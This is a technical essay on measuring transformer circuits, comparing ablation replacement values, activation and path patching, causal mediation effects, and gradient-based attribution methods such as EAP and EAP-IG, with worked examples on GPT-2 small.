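When a connection carries the same signal for every input, the choice of ablation can determine whether it belongs in the circuit. Miller and colleagues studied X-Proportion, a tiny transformer with weights compiled from a known program. At each position in a string of letters, it outputs the proportion of letters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only the positions of the letters. These are the same for every string, so resampling the connection changes nothing, and by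 that test it is not part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information, so it counts the connection as part of the circuit.

Earlier researchers tested three automated search methods on this network and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. They had defined the correct circuit by zero ablation, while the searches used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit by resampling, and changed two of the methods to ablate connections, as the third already did, all three recovered it perfectly. The program was fully known, so the disagreement could not have come from ignorance of how the network works.

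### How the 87% figure moves

Miller and colleagues identify six choices that go into an ablation experiment, including the replacement value. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made the same six choices. They then changed three of the choices used to obtain the 87% first published for the indirect object circuit.

| Choice | Options | Original test | Effect of changing it |
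|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Layers, heads, neurons, learned features | Heads | Not varied |
| What to ablate | Components, connections, whole paths | Components | Connections: much higher |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean, resample | Mean | Resample: lower |
| Positions | All, or only those the circuit leaves out | Only those left out | All: lower |
| Direction | Destroy the signal on a normal prompt, or restore it on a corrupted one | Destroy | Not varied |
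| Set | The circuit, or everything else | Everything else | Not varied |

Some combinations gave figures above 100% and others below zero. The drop from means to resampling was statistically significant for ablated components but not for ablated connections. The figure rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template, few enough for the average to retain traces of particular names.

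The way a circuit is defined determines some of these choices. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so an experimenter should test it by ablating connections at particular positions. That test gave a median well over 100%, which concerns Miller and colleagues because the test is the closest match to the original hypothesis. Ablating whole components was more lenient in one respect, since it left intact some connections that the hypothesis excludes.

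Zhang and colleagues measured the 26 heads again in 2026, with the MLPs intact and a separate floor for each kind of replacement. They did the same for circuits found by automated searches and for a small transformer that predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The table gives the recovered fractions.

| Task and circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
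| Indirect object: 26 heads found by hand | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| Indirect object: about 260 connections found automatically | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Python: 8 heads found by hand | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Python: 500 connections found automatically | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

The 0.956 is higher than the original 87% even though both tests used means. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues averaged over 128 prompts per template, although they also subtracted the floor, unlike in the original calculation.

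Optimal ablation recovers less than mean ablation for the 26 heads. This is consistent with the proof that optimal ablation gives the lowest loss, because Zhang and colleagues chose the constants to match the network's predictions over its whole vocabulary, while the table shows logit differences. They also used one constant for each component across all templates and positions, while the means they used for mean ablation varied with both.

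Resampling is not always the harshest test. In the Python task, the circuit found by hand scores higher than the automatic one under mean ablation but lower under resampling. Zhang and colleagues selected the automatic circuits in the table for their performance under resampling, so those circuits had an advantage there. A ranking of circuits can therefore depend on whether the final test uses the same replacement as the search.

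The choice of replacement sometimes matters much less. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments on five models and six tasks using means instead of zeros. The accuracy losses under the two replacements had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and 0.80 or 0.86, depending on the search method, for circuits made of single neurons. In *Beyond Importance* (2026), which tested how GPT-2 small recalls facts, the first MLP ranked highest whether the replacement was zeros, means or swapped activations, but the size of its effect varied.

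### When the choice specifies the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. A researcher who wants the indirect object circuit to include whatever decides that a name should come next should replace the removed components' outputs with zeros. A researcher who takes that decision as given and wants to know how the network picks the right name should use means over similar prompts instead. On this view, different percentages for the same circuit can all be correct because they measure different things.

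The reply is sufficient when a researcher has made a specific claim that only one replacement tests. If the claim is that Yavuz's neurons carry information about Paris, the right test is to swap in values from other questions, and the 27% is irrelevant. In X-Proportion, a researcher only has to decide whether tracking positions is part of the task. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026), a study of models that assess heart function from ultrasound videos, gives a similar case. Ablating the heart's ventricle in two frames and ablating it in the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model uses the ventricle. Both experiments were valid, but only the whole-clip ablation tested the claim at issue.

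The reply is less convincing when researchers use several replacements to answer the same question. Means, resampling and optimal constants are all meant to remove a component's information about the current prompt while keeping what all the prompts share. If they did only that, they would give the same result for the 26 heads. The gap between 0.644 and 0.956 must come partly from side effects, such as names that resampling brings in from another prompt, or averages unlike any activation the network normally produces. The number of prompts in an average is even harder to defend as part of the question, because researchers aren't trying to learn how the network would behave with an average over seven prompts in particular.

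To measure what percentage of a network's output a circuit controls, one has to specify what the rest of the network should receive in place of the circuit's signal. Asking what share the circuit controls doesn't specify this, much as asking what would have happened without some cause doesn't specify what would have happened in its place.

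## Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching replaces an activation in a run on one prompt with the corresponding activation from a run on a closely matched prompt, then measures how much the output changes. The change is expressed as a percentage of the difference between the two prompts' outputs, so it depends on how the prompts differ. Path patching does the same for a single connection or a chain of connections, which lets an experimenter separate a component's direct effect on the output from its effects through other components.

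### Patching one component

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", leads the network to answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", leads it to answer "Rome". The experimenter then

1. runs the network on the clean prompt and stores its activations,
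2. runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output, and
3. runs it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrites one component's activation with the stored clean value and lets everything after it compute as usual.

If m is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the result is

restored effect = (m(patched) − m(corrupted)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

A component scores 0% if the patch changes nothing and 100% if it restores the full clean logit difference. The experimenter repeats the third run for each component they want to test. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLPs, so a full sweep takes 156 patched runs per pair of prompts. For large models, researchers often use faster gradient approximations.

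The corrupted prompt determines what a patch can find. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) pair "The Colosseum is in" with several corrupted prompts. Patching with "The Louvre is in" finds components that process the landmark, while patching with "Il Colosseo è dentro" finds components that detect the language. Their examples for the indirect object task, which uses prompts like "Mary and John … John", show how much changing a single name can affect what a patch finds.

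| Corrupted prompt | What changes | What patching can find |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The names trade places throughout | Which name is right, but not its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The other name repeats | Which name is right and where it is |
| Mary and John … Alice | No name repeats | Whether a name repeats at all |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | Every name | Everything that depends on the names |

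Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes to the prompt for exploring a network, because these isolate what each component tracks. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

### Restoring and inserting

An experimenter can also work in the opposite direction, by inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run:

inserted effect = (m(clean) − m(patched)) / (m(clean) − m(corrupted))

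Researchers call restoring "denoising" and inserting "noising", even when neither involves noise. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric. In the toy network from earlier, suppose the clean prompt turns parts A and B on and the corrupted prompt turns both off. The restored effect of A is its recovered fraction, and the inserted effect is its removal fraction. These are equal only under the additive rule. If the output needs both parts, the restored effect is 0%, because B stays off, and the inserted effect is 100%. If either part is enough, the restored effect is 100% and the inserted effect is 0%, because B stays on.

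However, the restored effect can differ from the recovered fraction when one component feeds another. Suppose A feeds B, and only B writes to the output. The recovered fraction of A is 0%, because measuring it involves ablating B. The restored effect of A is 100%, because B computes its normal output from the restored A. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit in a corrupted run lets the clean signal travel through connections outside the circuit, whereas corrupting everything outside the circuit in a clean run does not.

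Heimersheim and Nanda give another example, an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. The network needs the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, so inserting a corrupted activation at any one of them has an effect of 100%, and the four effects add up to 400%. Restoring a clean activation has an effect only at the neuron. The other three score 0%, although the neuron's clean activation depends on all of them.

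The neuron's 100% therefore includes the effect of what earlier components computed on the clean prompt. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly notes that activation patching shows where information takes effect during a run, but the weights that produce that information may be elsewhere.

### Corruption methods and metrics

Early studies differed in how they corrupted the prompt. In 2022, Meng and colleagues added random noise to the subject of each prompt to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. When they restored groups of MLP layers at the subject's last token, the effects peaked in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on 145 pairs of prompts but replaced the subject with a similar one, and the clear peak around layer 16 largely disappeared. Across groups of different numbers of layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replaced subjects. But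 replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J.

Zhang and Nanda's tests on the indirect object circuit suggest why the methods give different results. On normal prompts, the name movers place an average of 58% of their attention on the right name. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" reverses the roles of the names but leaves this pattern intact. When noise is added to the second "John" instead, the name movers place 26% of their attention on one name and 21% on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference after replacement but only 49% after noise. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information, but they call their evidence tentative.

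Even without noise, the results depend on which words are replaced. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they replaced the second "John", they detected only one of the three name movers. When they changed the two names at the start of the sentence, they detected all three with almost every combination of corruption method and metric.

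They also found that probability is a poor metric for components that oppose the right answer. In the corrupted run, the right name has a probability of about 3%, so restoring a harmful head can lower it by at most 3 percentage points. Restoring head 11.10, a negative name mover, lowered it by 2.2 points, too little to stand out. With three unrelated names in the corrupted prompt, the probability starts at 0.05%, and neither negative name mover stands out. The logit difference can still reveal them because it has no floor. Patching corrupted activations into a clean run would also help, because the right name starts at about 49% there and has plenty of room to rise.

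Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer the logit difference but warn that it can improve when a patch damages the network. Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that only damages the network, so that it favours neither answer, brings the difference to 0, which counts as a restored effect of 50%. They therefore recommend checking the logits of the two answers separately.

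Zhang and Nanda also found that the effects of layers aren't additive. They restored 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL and compared the result with the sum of the layers' separate effects. The peak joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for 3 layers, 1.75 times for 5 and 1.59 times for 10. These effects were measured as changes in probability, which can make components appear to interact even when their effects on the logits are additive. But across metrics and corruption methods, the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum.

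By 2024, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers rarely used noise. The basic procedure has changed little since then. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability methods for non-experts, still uses two prompts and three runs. *reward-lens* (2026) applies the procedure to reward models, which score the answers of other models, using a preferred and a rejected answer as the pair. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) patches whole groups of token positions in models such as Gemma-4-E4B-it, and gives 95% confidence intervals calculated by resampling the source prompts. Terminology is still inconsistent. *Causal Abstraction* notes that some papers count zero ablation as activation patching and others don't.

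Heimersheim and Nanda also advised using activation patching instead of ablation in most situations. Work on weight-sparse transformers has since shown a serious drawback to following that advice.

### What a matched pair hides

If a component has the same activation on both prompts, copying that activation from one run to the other changes nothing. The component's measured effect is then 0% in both directions, however much the network depends on it.

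In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they patched activations from a prompt with a different number into all the attention heads, the predictions changed greatly, but the probability that a number came next stayed at 88.1%. When they used activations from a noisy input instead, it fell to 26.9%. Two heads, 5.6 and 6.1, seem to help detect that a number comes before the hyphen. Patching noisy activations into either head lowered the probability of a number by about 4 to 6 percentage points, while patching in activations from a prompt with a different number had almost no effect.

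Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider this an advantage because it let them exclude heads that only recognise a number and focus on those that use its value. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, consider it a problem because they wanted circuits that include everything a task needs.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit that could choose between two completions accurately enough. They replaced everything outside the circuit with its average over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

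In one task, the model has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string. For example, it should later continue `current` with `.add` if the code began with `current = set()`, or with `+=` if it began with `current = ""`. In a version of the task where the variable is always called `current`, the circuit seems to work in two steps. One attention head copies the variable's name to the position of `set()` or `""`. When `current` appears again, a later head uses the name to find that position and copies the type from it.

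In another version of the task, the name varies between pairs of prompts but is the same within each pair. Activation patching therefore replaces the name with itself and finds no effect. According to Gao and colleagues, it completely misses the part of the circuit that copies the name to the final token. Mean ablation can reveal that part because averages over the training data do not contain the particular name. In Gao and colleagues' early experiments, circuits scored well much more easily with activation patching but were unsatisfying on inspection.

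This can inflate a circuit's percentage. Suppose a circuit contains the components that carry the type but none of those that carry the name. If an experimenter replaces all activations outside the circuit with those from the other prompt in the pair, the components outside it still supply the name. The circuit can then recover 100% of the difference between the outputs while doing only part of the computation that produces either one.

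Taking replacement values from another pair would also expose the missing part, because the name would usually be different. It would not expose a signal that is the same on every prompt, like the one Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B. Only zeros or an average over other kinds of text could remove such a signal. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation a weaker test than causal scrubbing, which takes replacements from the full range of values a component normally has, and found that their circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing.

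### From components to connections and paths

Patching a whole component can fail to distinguish different arrangements, such as two that Heimersheim and Nanda compare. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads from A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching only the direct connection from A to the output distinguishes them, because that patch has no effect in the first arrangement.

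A path is a chain of connections from input to output. Testing whole paths gives the most specific results, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or skip them all, then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 26 routes per layer and 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, paths through all 12 layers, even without separating token positions or the queries, keys and values of each head. Experimenters therefore usually patch a few connections at a time or test large groups of paths together.

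Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find the indirect object circuit. To measure how a head h affects a set of receivers R, the experimenter

1. runs the network on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and stores both sets of activations,
2. runs the original prompt again with h at its value from the second prompt and every other head at its original value, and records the inputs that reach R, and
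3. runs the original prompt once more, gives R those recorded inputs, and lets everything after R compute normally.

The resulting change in the behaviour metric is the effect of h through R. If R is the output, the second step already gives this effect. The second step recomputes the MLPs between h and R, so a "direct" path in this study can pass through MLPs but not through other heads.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, starting with the direct path from each head to the logits at the end of the prompt. Their second prompts had three different names and no right answer. Patching head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 caused a large drop in the logit difference, and patching 10.7 or 11.10 caused a large rise. Path patching showed that these heads matter but not what they do, so Wang and colleagues also simulated each head attending fully to a name and checked whether that name was among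 the five tokens whose logits rose most. For 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 it was among them more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head, so they called these three heads name movers.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the heads that influence where the name movers attend. The name movers' values seemed only to copy names, and their keys for "Mary" come from a position before the second "John", which left the queries at the end of the prompt. They patched the paths from every earlier head to those queries and identified heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When they patched all four at once, the name movers shifted attention from "Mary" to the first "John", so they called these four the S-inhibition heads.

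The S-inhibition heads attend mostly to the second "John", but they also carry the position of the first. To find where this information came from, Wang and colleagues patched paths into the S-inhibition heads' values. Four earlier heads had substantial effects. They identified the two that attend from the second "John" to the first as duplicate token heads, and the two that attend to the token after the first as induction heads. They then found the previous token heads by patching the induction heads' keys. Changing only the position information carried by the duplicate token and induction heads reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

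Ordinary activation patching would have missed much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda did not find all of it themselves, and they conclude from this that doing so takes both path patching and extensive manual inspection.

### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned path patching into a test for any claim about which paths matter. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to its input. On input x, the network's output is

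f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input appears four times, once for each path. If each appearance gets its own label, the formula becomes

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

An experimenter can now change the input to one path without affecting the others. To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀, for example, the experimenter sets x₃ to a different input and keeps the original for x₀, x₁ and x₂. If the claim is true, the output stays the same.

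The score for a claim is

proportion explained = 1 − (average change when the "unimportant" paths get another input) / (average change when all paths do)

The denominator can make a weak claim look strong. If the network is usually right and very confident, swapping in another input raises its loss so much that even a poor claim scores close to 100%.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to study induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" predicts "athan" the next time it sees "N". In a model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, they tested a standard explanation of how two second-layer heads do this. The explanation makes separate claims about the information reaching the heads' values, queries and keys. The claims explained 64.1% for values, 48.7% for queries and 53.3% for keys. Together they explained 28.2%.

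The combined figure is lower because, under each claim, some paths are unimportant, so combining the claims removes more of the network than any single claim does. The unexplained proportions aren't additive either. They total 133.9% for the separate claims (35.9%, 51.3% and 46.7%), but the combined claim leaves only 71.8% unexplained.

The researchers then raised the combined figure to 73.5% by adding paths they had wrongly excluded. Some of these paths let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one. Others involved one head's separate tendency to repeat words that often recur in text. Part of the behaviour the original explanation missed was therefore not induction.

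Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that a high score does not mean a set of paths is complete. If a network's output is the majority vote of identical parts, any majority of them explains 100% of its behaviour.

### Direct and indirect effects

These experiments are a form of causal mediation analysis, which researchers in other fields use to measure how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable (a mediator). *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) brought the method to language models to study gender bias, treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between the prompt and the output. For example, replacing "nurse" with "man" in "The nurse said that" changes the model's continuation from "she" to "he". The analysis measures how much of that change passes through a given neuron or head.

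Suppose the input X changes from x to x′. Let Z(x) be the mediator's normal value on input x, and let Y(x, z) be the output when the input is x and the mediator has the value z. Then

total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))

indirect effect = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))

The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes from x to x′ but the mediator keeps its value from x. The indirect effect is the change in output when the input stays at x but the mediator takes its value from x′. If x is the corrupted prompt and x′ is the clean one, a component's restored effect is its indirect effect divided by the total effect.

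*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) explains why the indirect effect needs this definition. An experimenter can isolate a direct effect by holding the mediators constant, but in a nonlinear system, holding variables constant cannot isolate the indirect effect. Pearl instead gave the mediator the value it would have had under the other input.

A simple example shows that the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total. Let

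Y = X + Z + XZ, with Z = X

and let X change from 0 to 1.

| Experiment | X | Z | Y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Change both (total effect) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Change only X (direct effect) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Change only Z (indirect effect) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The total effect is 3. The direct and indirect effects are 1 each, and the remaining 1 is the interaction, which comes from the term XZ and appears only when both routes are active. Each route alone therefore accounts for a third of the total effect, and the interaction accounts for the other third.

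The shares are different if X and Z both start at 1. Setting only Z back to 0 lowers Y from 3 to 1, and setting only X back to 0 has the same effect. Each route now accounts for 67%, so the shares add up to 133%. As before, restoring and inserting give different results because inserting a corrupted value counts the whole interaction as part of each route.

The direct effect also depends on the value at which the experimenter holds the mediator. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2019), a later paper with the same main title, distinguishes Pearl's "natural" direct effect, defined above, from a "controlled" one, in which the experimenter sets the mediator to a chosen value z. In the example, the controlled direct effect is 1 + z, so it is 1 when z is 0 and 11 when z is 10.

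Interactions like XZ are built into transformers, because an attention head multiplies the values it reads by its attention weights. Suppose a head contributes to the right answer only when it attends to the right position and reads the right value there. In a corrupted run where both are wrong, restoring either one alone may do nothing, while restoring both recovers the head's whole contribution. That contribution then can't be divided into separate shares for the paths into the head's queries and the paths into its values.

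If the paths' effects add up, each one can be read as that path's share of the difference between two outputs. Patching in both directions helps check this, because any gap between the inserted and restored effects comes from interaction, as with the removal and recovered fractions. If the two effects agree on individual prompts, there is no net interaction to allocate. Agreement on average is weaker evidence, because positive and negative interactions can cancel across prompts.

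Even without interaction, adding the effects of successive steps in the same path is a mistake. The residual stream after any layer, taken at all positions, carries everything that later layers receive. Restoring all of it therefore recovers 100% of the difference at each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, and adding these effects would give a meaningless total of 1,200%. Adding the S-inhibition heads' effect on the name movers to the name movers' effect on the output would be the same mistake, because much of the second effect depends on the first.

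An experimenter can make the routes' shares add up to 100% by restoring the routes one at a time and leaving each one restored. In the example, restoring the direct route first adds 1 to Y, and restoring the mediator then adds 2, so the direct route's share is 33% and the indirect route's is 67%. Reversing the order swaps the shares, because the share of the route restored last always includes the interaction.

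## Attribution: dividing the output without removing anything

Attribution methods divide a network's output among its parts using activations and gradients from a few runs, so an experimenter doesn't have to patch each part separately. Some of these methods calculate the shares in a way that makes them always add up to 100%, even when the parts interact. But removing a part with a 30% share would not necessarily reduce the output by 30%.

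### Direct logit attribution

The simplest method starts from the residual sum, which a linear map turns into logits. If nothing came between the sum and the map, each logit would split into one contribution per term, because applying a linear map to a sum is the same as applying it to each term and adding the results.

Layer normalisation does come between them. It subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned constant. Only the division is nonlinear, because σ depends on the whole vector. Direct logit attribution holds σ at its value from the normal run. For GPT-2 small, the logit of a token t is then

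logit of t = (w · x₁ + w · x₂ + … + w · x₁₅₇) / σ + c

where x₁ to x₁₅₇ are the terms of the residual sum, w is a fixed vector for the token and c is a constant that is the same for every prompt. The part that belongs to component i is w · xᵢ / σ. The parts and the constant add up to the logit exactly, however the components influenced each other earlier in the run.

A component's share of a single logit means little, because adding the same number to every logit changes the share but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A component that adds 5 to a logit of 10 has a 50% share, but if all the logits were 10 higher, its share would be 25% and the prediction would be the same. It is better to divide the difference between two logits, because the added number cancels.

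Even a component's share of the logit difference does not predict the effect of removing it, partly because of the normalisation. Suppose two components contribute 3 and 1 before division by σ, and σ is 2. The logit difference is then 2, and the first component's share is 75%. If removing that component lowers σ to 1, the other one contributes 1 instead of 0.5, so the logit difference falls by only 50%, from 2 to 1.

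Another reason is that the method attributes the output to the components that write the answer directly, not to those that caused them to write it. In the indirect object circuit, the name movers therefore get credit for the effect that the S-inhibition heads have through them. Removing the name movers also reduces the output by less than their share suggests, because the backup name movers partly compensate.

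The method also implicitly uses zero as a replacement value. A component's share of the logit difference equals the amount that would be lost if an experimenter replaced its output with zeros on the direct path to the logits and kept σ fixed. Replacing each component's output with its average instead would give different shares, and a component that writes the same vector on every prompt would have a share of zero.

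Direct contributions can still show how a network gets an answer wrong. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) studied how seven language models close brackets in code when the right answer is a single token made up of one, two, three or four closing parentheses. They converted each attention head's output into token scores and checked whether the right token scored higher than the other three. In CodeLlama-7b, one head in layer 30 was right almost 100% of the time across the four versions of the task, while the full model averaged 96%, so in some of the model's errors other components must have outweighed this head's correct contribution. When Rai and colleagues scaled up the outputs of the most reliable components, accuracy in some of the models rose from 0% to around 100%.

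Most of the components examined raised the logits of wrong tokens along with that of the right one. A component that adds 5 to the logits of both the right token and a wrong one contributes a large share of the right token's logit but none of the difference between the two.

### Estimating patches from gradients

Direct logit attribution leaves out everything a component does through later components. Exact patching includes these effects, but testing k components on n examples takes on the order of n × k runs, as *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) points out. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates all the results at once from the gradient, the rate at which the behaviour metric m changes as an activation changes. For a component with normal activation a and replacement a′,

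estimated change in m = (a′ − a) · (gradient of m at a)

This is the first term of a Taylor expansion. It is exact when m depends linearly on the activation and usually accurate when a′ is close to a. One backward pass gives the gradient for every activation in the network, so each pair of prompts needs only a forward pass on each prompt and a backward pass on the clean one.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) extends the estimate to connections. If component v reads from component u, patching only the connection between them changes v's input by u′ − u, because that input is a sum. The estimate is therefore

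estimated change in m = (u′ − u) · (gradient of m with respect to v's input)

Testing each of the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts would take more than 32 million patched runs. EAP needs 2,000 forward passes and 1,000 backward passes.

The usual version, which Li and Subramani describe for whole components, adds the scores from all token positions. A component that helps at one position and hurts at another can therefore score close to zero. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores positions separately and matches spans of text that play the same role, so the method also works on prompts of different lengths.

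Unlike direct contributions, the EAP scores of all connections don't generally add up to 100%, because EAP can credit each successive connection in the same path with the whole effect.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A gradient describes only small changes, so it can miss the effect of a large one. Let *m* = min(1, *a*), where *a* is normally 2. A small change in *a* doesn't affect *m*, so the gradient is zero and so is the attribution patching score. But replacing *a* with zero reduces *m* from 1 to 0. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) describe an extreme case with KL divergence in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. The divergence between the patched and normal predictions is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has been patched. Its gradient there is also zero, so EAP would give every connection a score of zero.

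Integrated gradients address this by averaging the gradient over a straight path from a baseline x′ to the normal value x. The score of part i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × (average of ∂m/∂xᵢ along the path from x′ to x)

The scores add up to m(x) − m(x′), because the small changes along a path sum to the total change. In the example above, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by 2 gives a score of 1, the full output.

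With two inputs, integrated gradients can disagree with every single removal. Let

m = min(1, a + b), with a = b = 1

and let zero be both the baseline and the replacement. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the output rises until a and b reach ½ and then stays at 1. Each input has a gradient of 1 for half the path, so each gets a score of ½.

| Method | a | b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient in the normal run | 0% | 0% | 0% |
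| Removing one input | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient with both inputs at zero | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Restoring one input while the other is at zero | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Removing either input alone changes nothing, as the gradient in the normal run correctly indicates, so integrated gradients don't correct an error here. They divide the effect of removing both inputs equally between the two, as the Shapley value does. The 50% assigned to a therefore doesn't predict the effect of removing a alone.

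The division also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a = ½ and b = 0, the output can rise by only ½. Along the new path, a gets ⅙ and b gets ⅓, which are 33% and 67% of the increase. For language models, Bau Lab's *Week 7*, course notes on attribution, lists zero embeddings, padding tokens, average embeddings and random text as possible baselines, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

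### How well the scores find circuits

Hanna and colleagues combined the two ideas in a method called EAP-IG. They run the network on five blends of the clean and corrupted prompts' embeddings, average the gradient at each connection's receiving end, and multiply the average by the difference between the sender's two activations. The scores for all the connections in a network do not add up to the change in output, because successive connections count the same effect more than once and because blending the inputs along a straight line does not move the hidden activations along one. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for finding circuits, nevertheless states that the method satisfies the completeness axiom of integrated gradients, which requires the scores to add up to that change.

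Hanna and colleagues tested EAP and EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They used each method's scores to build circuits of 30 to 2,000 connections, replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt, and measured the recovered fraction. They also built circuits from exact patching scores, which both methods are meant to approximate.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | Exact patching |
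|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Both level off near 60% | Soon passes 80% |
| Gender bias ("The nurse said that" → "she") | Similar; both pass 80% | Better up to 500 connections |
| Later year ("from the year 1741 to the year 17") | About 10 points higher in small circuits | No clear lead |
| Country of a capital ("Tirana, the capital of") | At least 20 points higher at every size | No clear lead |
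| Verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet") | Far higher; EAP recovers nothing below 1,000 connections | Also avoids EAP's failure |
| Category of a word ("diamonds, and other") | Far higher; with KL divergence it reaches 100%, and EAP about half | Below EAP-IG with KL divergence |

EAP failed at verb agreement partly because it gave a low score to a connection the network needs, the one from the embedding to the first MLP. Many heads in its circuits also had no incoming connections. Hanna and colleagues remove such heads because all their inputs are corrupted, and doing so removed the entire circuit at 100 and 200 connections.

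The evidence is mixed on whether EAP-IG finds better circuits because it estimates patching effects more accurately. On every task, its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching, higher than EAP's. But its total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full list of connections more like exact patching did. EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 or so connections. The scores are therefore more useful for choosing a circuit than for measuring how much each connection controls.

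Exact scores don't guarantee the best circuit either, as the results for word categories show. They test each connection separately, but the connections interact. The EAP-IG circuit recovered 100% on that task, but Hanna and colleagues suspect it may have left out heads that oppose the right answer.

EAP-IG is still common in 2026. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses it to find how many connections a circuit needs to recover at least 85% of a behaviour, and reports the number for several recovery targets because no single cutoff is standard. The paper also pilots EAP-GP, a newer variant designed to reduce saturation.

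*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared EAP and EAP-IG with a method that needs no corrupted prompts. The method computes gradients with respect to the network's weights on several paraphrases of each prompt, and looks for directions that the gradients share. When the researchers patched the top-ranked attention heads on six tasks in GPT-2 small, the new method's rankings did about as well as those from EAP and EAP-IG, or better. On the indirect object task, the ten highest-ranked heads under both the new method and EAP-IG all belonged to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand. Agreement about which heads matter most doesn't establish how much of the output each one controls, since the ranking would be the same whether the top head controlled 20% of the output or 60%.

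### Attribution graphs

The methods so far score heads, MLPs or the connections between them, and each of these can play many unrelated roles. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) wanted smaller parts with recognisable meanings, so they trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a language model's MLPs. It can have millions of features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training penalises activity, so only a small fraction are active at any token. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

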